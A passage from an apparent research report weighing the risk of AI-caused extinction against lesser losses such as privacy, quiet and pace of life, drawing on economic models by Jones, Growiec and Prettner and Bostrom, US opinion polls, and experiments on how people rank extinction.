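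The limit of one in 100,000 is about 4,000 times stricter than Jones's 4.9% for the same *γ*, mostly because the two models place different values on life today. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times what they would need for life to be just better than death. With *γ* at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates gives a limit of about 8%. The one-in-100,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much risk real people would accept.

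In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, "cornucopia", AI takes over permanently and happens to share human goals. They think the fastest growth requires this takeover because slow human decisions would hold it back. Their model measures wellbeing by consumption alone, so losing control doesn't count as a loss as long as people get richer. They mention the loss of agency, purpose and social ties only as side effects that could eventually endanger humanity's survival or leave it permanently incapacitated.

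### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will probably die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. In his 2026 paper on timing, he asks when people who care only about those already alive should accept the risk of building superintelligence.

Suppose people have *L*₀ years left on average without superintelligence and *L*₁ years if it goes well, and that *w*₀ and *w*₁ measure how good each of those years is. Launching it at once gives them a better life in expectation if the risk of immediate death is below

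1 − (*w*₀ × *L*₀) / (*w*₁ × *L*₁).

Bostrom writes the same formula with death rates in place of life expectancies. He sets remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence (*L*₀) and 1,400 years with it if people survive (*L*₁). The second figure is about how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If life is equally good either way, people should accept any risk below 97% that superintelligence kills them. If surviving gave them only 60 more years, the limit would be a third, or two thirds if those years were also twice as good.

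These figures compare launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk of a launch is 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk. Deaths during that year offset only 1.25 points of this gain, because the people who die would have had a 50% chance of surviving the launch. On these assumptions, waiting remains worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk has fallen to roughly 20%.

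In most of Bostrom's more detailed cases, the best delay is also less than ten years. An early launch is best if safety progress is very fast, because the system is soon safe enough, or very slow, because waiting gains little. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In many of his models, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

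The best launch date also varies from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not be able to wait, so they have more reason to want an early launch. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who has lived about 70 years gains little from living longer, which favours a much later launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem unattractive now mostly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

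#### Objections to counting life years

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that people also want things a count of good years doesn't include, such as living in "a world which they understand". Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he doesn't endorse this way of counting overall and was working out one part of a more complicated ethical view.

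Another commenter noticed that Bostrom treats the risk of extinction as the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without the launch, so the launch would be justified under the simple formula, though hardly anyone would approve of it. The average also doesn't show who gets the extra years, which matters a great deal if only the rich could afford the treatment.

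Others complained that the main models leave out slower ways to extend life, such as better medicine without superintelligence. If doctors could keep people alive for an extra 50 years, far fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but notes that such progress has been slow so far.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper does not address consent. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a 1,000-year life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he considers too strict, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Unlike a patient with heart disease, who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

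### What the models leave out

The economic models leave out most of the losses that people might survive. They measure wellbeing by consumption and length of life, so in these models someone whom machines watch and interrupt all day is as well off as someone with the same income who has privacy and quiet. Growth of 30% a year would make people about 14 times richer in a decade, and the models count this as pure gain, even if people found it hard to keep up with the changes. The models also describe a single average person, so they omit the losses of people who are outbid for scarce goods such as lake houses.

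Bostrom's model could include these losses by setting *w*₁ lower than *w*₀, which would mean life is worse after superintelligence. But he mostly uses the weights to ask what would happen if life got better.

Jones's formula implies that lost goods could matter a great deal to rich people. With *γ* at 2, infinite wealth raises the value of a year only from 6 to 7. Someone who became infinitely rich but lost more than a seventh of what makes life good would therefore be worse off than the average American today, even if AI carried no risk of extinction. In Jones's model, people have reason to be careful about extinction because extra wealth soon adds little to the value of life. They have the same reason to be careful about losing privacy and quiet.

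### Adding the lost goods

A simple formula can combine the risk of death with the losses that survivors would suffer. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without AI and *G* years if they survive its arrival. Let *p* be the risk that its arrival kills them and *q* the share of life's value that survivors lose, after subtracting any improvements. AI makes their lives better in expectation if

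(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *G* > 40.

With a 20% risk of death and 400 years for survivors, people could lose up to 87.5% of what makes each year good without being worse off in expectation, because 0.8 × 0.125 × 400 = 40, the number of years they would otherwise have. If survivors get only 60 years, the limit falls to about 17%. The table gives the largest worthwhile loss for other values.

| Risk of death | 60 years | 100 years | 400 years | 1,400 years |
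|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 58% | 89% | 97% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 87.5% | 96% |
| 50% | None | 20% | 80% | 94% |

Whether the losses are worth accepting depends most on how much longer AI would let people live. If AI stops ageing, people who care mainly about their own good years should accept very large losses of privacy and quiet, along with a considerable risk of death. If AI only improves today's medicine, even a moderate loss would outweigh the benefit. Someone who fears survival as Grace does therefore has to consider how many more years they would gain.

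How much loss a person could accept also depends on age. If AI gives every survivor 20 extra years, again with a 20% risk of death, a 20-year-old with 60 years left could accept a loss of only about 6% in the value of each year, while an 80-year-old with eight years left could accept 64%. The 60-year-old woman from the start of the report could accept about 31% if she has 25 years left. She should therefore welcome AI if it makes each year 10% less valuable to her, but a young neighbour with the same losses should not.

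The formula treats every year as equally valuable. Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years gradually matter less, with the curvature taken from health research. In that version, the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. With a 20% risk of death, the largest acceptable loss then falls from 87.5% to 77% for a life of 400 years, and from 17% to 7% for a life of 60 years. A person who sees no point in living past a certain age would accept only a smaller loss.

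It also spreads the loss evenly over a survivor's life. Someone who lost half of life's value for 20 years and then adapted completely would lose the equivalent of ten good years. That is a sixth of a 60-year life, the limit in the table, but 2.5% of a 400-year one. A loss that grew over time, as surveillance might under a worsening government, would do more damage to a long life than to a short one. If the government made life worse than death, *q* would be above 100%, and every extra year would make the outcome worse.

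Using average values for *G* and *q* can make AI look better than it is, because AI powerful enough to extend life by centuries would probably also change life the most. Suppose survivors are equally likely to get 400 years with an 80% loss of value or 60 years with a 10% loss. Those futures are worth 80 and 54 good years, or 67 on average. But multiplying the average length of 230 years by the average remaining value of 55% gives 126.5 good years, almost twice as many.

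Finally, the formula compares AI now with no AI, and leaves out any later launch that would be safer or protect more of what people value. It also gives no weight to future generations or to consent. One commenter on Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If people have 40 years left on average, that would allow at least four more years of waiting, which they could use to secure privacy laws as well as to make AI safer.

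## What surveys and experiments show about people's priorities

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Polls can show what people fear losing and whether they give priority to preventing extinction, but they can't provide that consent. Most of the recent evidence comes from the United States, so it is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

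### What Americans expect to lose

In a June 2026 Pew poll, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, and only 5% expected more, according to TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March, and 41% of those in work were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. These answers used to vary more with age than they do now, though McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that young adults' concern is still rising.

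People also expect to lose abilities and relationships. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* describes a 2025 survey in which more US adults expected AI to harm than benefit each of 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence, over the next ten years. In a Pew study from September 2025, 61% of young adults thought AI could harm their ability to think creatively. These are predictions, and people may misjudge how AI will affect their own minds.

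Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that most Americans expect AI to put their personal information at risk. Yet about one in four Americans uses a chatbot every day, and one in ten uses one for emotional support. This fits Saffo's prediction that people will give up solitude for something they like, but it doesn't show that they think the trade is worthwhile, since someone might use a chatbot at work because everyone else does.

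Pollsters rarely ask about quiet or room to live in. The closest question is whether people would accept a data centre in their area. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed one and 21% supported one. The opposition reflects concerns about noise and land use, but also other objections, such as higher electricity bills.

The survey question closest to temporal space is whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same result from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In its survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September (margin of error 2.9 percentage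 points), 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought the government should give high priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control.

People who say AI is developing "too fast" may have unrelated reasons. Someone who wants time to learn a new trade and someone who wants safety researchers to have time to prevent extinction would both welcome a slowdown, but if a company solved the safety problem tomorrow, only the second person would be satisfied.

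### Why separate answers don't make a ranking

In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, Americans said how concerned they were about various effects of technology in general, including extinction and lesser losses. The survey found that 83% were very or somewhat concerned about personal privacy, 76% about government surveillance and 41% about a technology ending the human race. These figures don't necessarily mean that Americans care twice as much about privacy as about survival.

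People's concern about something depends on both how likely they think it is and how bad it would be. Suppose a man is sure that companies will collect his private data and thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance of extinction. He might tell YouGov that he is very concerned about privacy and not very concerned about extinction, even though he would give up all his privacy to save humanity. If everyone thought like him, the poll would find much more concern about privacy than about extinction, although everyone considered extinction worse.

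The percentages also don't show how strongly people feel. At least 24% of Americans must be concerned about both, because 83% and 41% add up to 124%. The figures don't show which of the two those people would rather prevent.

Comparing different polls is harder still, because small changes in a question produce very different answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

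| Poll | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 2026 | How concerned they were that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it was likely |
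| Jain, May–June 2026 | Which two political issues mattered most to them | 6% included AI |

A person could consistently be in the 73% but not the 27%, since something can be worrying without being likely. The bottom two rows are more surprising, because a quarter of voters thought AI could end humanity but left it off their list of top issues. Jain's title says they "don't care", but they may instead doubt that voting would help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

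Some people who worry about survival fear human misuse of AI more than a machine takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Concern about AI ending humanity has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A ranking of people's priorities based on one year's answers might therefore soon be out of date.

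Survey questions are better when they ask separately how likely a risk is and how much harm it would do. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts, who rated the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks, from loss of privacy to existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two ratings still wouldn't give an expected loss, because an impact of 10 on a survey scale doesn't mean twice as much harm as a 5, and a ten-point scale can't show that extinction might be a million times worse than a data leak.

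People's answers also change when they are told how much they would have to give up. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down, but its question didn't say by how much. Someone who would accept a six-month delay might refuse a twenty-year one if they had an illness that AI could help cure.

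### Extinction compared with near-extinction

Parfit expected most people to disagree with his view that the last 1% of deaths would matter more than the first 99%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*.

Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then judged which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

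Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third version added a reminder that survivors could go on to a long future. In the fourth, humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and then live for a very long time in a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

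| Version | UK adults (1,251) | US adults (855) | Oxford students (196) | People who put existential risk first (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they see the question without additional information. Schubert and colleagues explain the result partly by sympathy for the victims. If people judge by the number of deaths, killing 80% is most of the way to killing everyone, and they pay less attention to that number when the victims are zebras or nobody dies. Reminding people of the distant future also had a large effect, which suggests that many hadn't thought about it before.

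Leaving out people who gave an unexpected ranking makes extinction seem to matter more than it did to the whole sample. With them included, the British figure is 19% for the plain version and 67% for the utopia. The students also look less unusual. Only two thirds of those who saw the plain version gave the expected ranking, so the 37% in the table falls to 24% when all of them are counted.

Besides a better future, the utopia version included a guarantee that humanity would recover, which the plain version left open, and a statement that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. These additions may explain some of the rise from 50% to 77%. But in an earlier study of 183 Americans in the same paper, participants who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

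This matters for the dispute between Maxipok and its critics because it suggests that for ordinary people, as for MacAskill, the value of survival depends on what survivors get. On average, those 183 Americans expected a surviving future to be only slightly better than the present. If people came to expect a future in which machines watched and hurried them all day, they might be less inclined to see extinction as uniquely bad. But this is a guess, because the researchers only described futures at least as good as the present. They also compared extinction with billions of deaths, which is much worse than anything the woman of sixty suffers.

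### Extinction compared with everyday problems

Healthcare, schools and poverty are closer in scale to the losses short of extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people about these issues in several ways and got answers that seem to conflict.

In July 2022, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The question didn't list any competing priorities, which made it easier to agree. In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

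The average rank doesn't show how divided people were over extinction. The ranks they gave it had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.73, compared with about 2.29 if everyone had placed it at random. So probably a large group put extinction near the top, a larger group put it near the bottom, and relatively few people put it in the middle.

People ranked extinction low even though they thought it was possible. The median American in the 2022 study gave it a 5% chance of happening within 100 years, which would mean about 400 million expected deaths among people alive today. But the median respondent said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. When 143 people in China answered the same questions in February 2023, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

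Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, which made the danger to the whole world look larger by comparison. The median chance of extinction they required before making it the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but their priorities didn't change. In another experiment, with 568 people, half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values and were then told to use the method. They gave extinction no higher priority than the others did.

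This suggests that Bostrom's calculation is less likely to persuade the public, though people don't necessarily reject it. They may care more about present suffering than about future lives, or doubt that anyone knows how to spend the money well. The researchers didn't test either explanation thoroughly.

Even direct comparisons gave unstable results. In both experiments, people used a scale from −3, strongly favouring work on a current issue such as education, to +3, strongly favouring work to prevent extinction. Among people given no training or extra scenario, the average was 0.54 in January 2023, slightly favouring extinction work, and −0.68 in March, slightly favouring the current issue. The January participants had just imagined a danger that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have made extinction more vivid. Because answers changed so easily, the public probably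 has no settled view of how much preventing extinction matters relative to other issues.

People seem to discount the interests of AI systems. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies online, measured concern about 16 possible problems with AI, and the suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin, probably because many people doubt that machines can suffer. But digital minds make up nearly all the lives in the largest estimates of the future population, so those estimates depend on the beings the public worries about least.

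### Whether talk of extinction distracts from lesser harms

If people's attention is limited, warnings about extinction could make smaller losses worse by drawing attention away from them. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The critics have a plausible account of how this would happen. A company facing questions about biased software or stolen data would much rather discuss a machine that nobody has built yet. Warning about that machine lets the company's executives present themselves as responsible and also advertises how powerful their products are. Legislators then invite the executives to advise on the rules. A committee with time for one AI hearing spends it on extinction, and a family denied a mortgage by a biased lending system gets no help.

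Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this case into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: hype and investment increase, executives dominate the policy debate and favour regulating themselves, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for the future. They find the first two poorly supported. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction, but so did many academics and others with nothing to sell. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

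#### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction reduce public concern about other harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, whom they recruited online and balanced by sex and political views:

- 3,000 Americans on 1 February;
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May;
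- 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

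If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have been less concerned about these harms than the control group. The table shows how their average answers differed from the control group's.

| Judgment | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
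| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them remained significant. The −0.42 supports the critics and just missed the usual threshold, but the effect disappeared in the larger third experiment.

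The headlines therefore made people more worried about extinction but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, they became slightly more worried about immediate harms too. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is the normal pattern, because someone who learns that AI is dangerous in one way becomes more likely to believe it is dangerous in others. In the third experiment, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

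#### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi showed people only five headlines and measured their reactions straight away, so they couldn't detect what years of coverage might do. Participants could also rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas newspapers and legislatures have to choose among dangers because front-page space, time and money are limited. The immediate harms in the study were things like bias, misinformation and job losses, not lost quiet or a faster pace of life.

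The critics' main charge is about institutions, so experiments on the public can't settle it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the results count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.

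The early policy record is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic dangers. A few days later, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers. Neither event shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers could compare legislatures that held hearings on extinction with similar ones that didn't, and count the laws on privacy or lending that each passed afterwards. They could also show a warning about extinction to some grant-makers but not others, then ask them all to divide a fixed budget.

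Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction fails to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for groups that try to engage the public on AI, argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine rapid growth. Their message tests suggest that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who want to prevent extinction may have a practical reason to talk about lesser losses.

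### The question nobody has asked

None of these studies tests whether people would give up quiet, room to live in or time to respond in return for a lower risk of extinction. Coleman and colleagues compare extinction with existing problems, Schubert and colleagues compare it with mass death, and the polls on AI mostly cover one fear at a time.

A suitable question would offer two policies that differ in only two ways. For example:

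| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone in the next 20 years | 3 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Privacy at home, for the rest of your life | The same as now | Devices record and interpret nearly everything you do |
| Income, health and everything else | The same as now | The same as now |

Researchers would vary the first row until they found the point at which a person could hardly choose. If *a* and *b* are the risks under the two policies at that point, and the person cares only about their own future, the share of life's value that they would lose with their privacy is

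*q* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

Someone who finds the choice in the table difficult would put the loss at about 1%, and someone who would accept the recordings only if they cut the risk from 10% to 2% would put it at about 8%. These figures could replace the invented values of *q* in the earlier calculations for people alive today. The same method would work for temporal space, using rules that change every day instead of every year, and for quiet, using machines that may interrupt at any hour.

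Many people care about more than their own future, so some participants should see a version in which the danger would kill only them. Suppose people would accept the recordings for a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction, but would require an eight-point cut in the risk of their own death. They would be giving extinction about eight times the weight of their own death. That is far less than the astronomical sums imply, but far more than pure self-interest would suggest.

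Other versions could test the points on which the main views disagree. They could vary whether the loss lasts 20 years or forever, and whether it falls on the participant or on strangers born in 2200. They could also give participants something in return, such as an excellent AI companion in place of solitude. If the replacement hardly changed the risk participants would accept, that would count against the hope that replacements can make up for what people lose.

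The answers would still be hypothetical. Imas and Madarász could make people pay for their T-shirts, but no researcher can make participants' choices change their actual risk of extinction. Experiencing the loss might help people judge it, since few know what it is like to have machines interrupt them all day. Researchers could have some participants live that way for two weeks before answering, and compare them with people who had only read the description. If the first group demanded a much larger reduction in risk, people have been underestimating the loss. If they demanded a smaller one, people may adapt faster than Grace fears, at least over two weeks.
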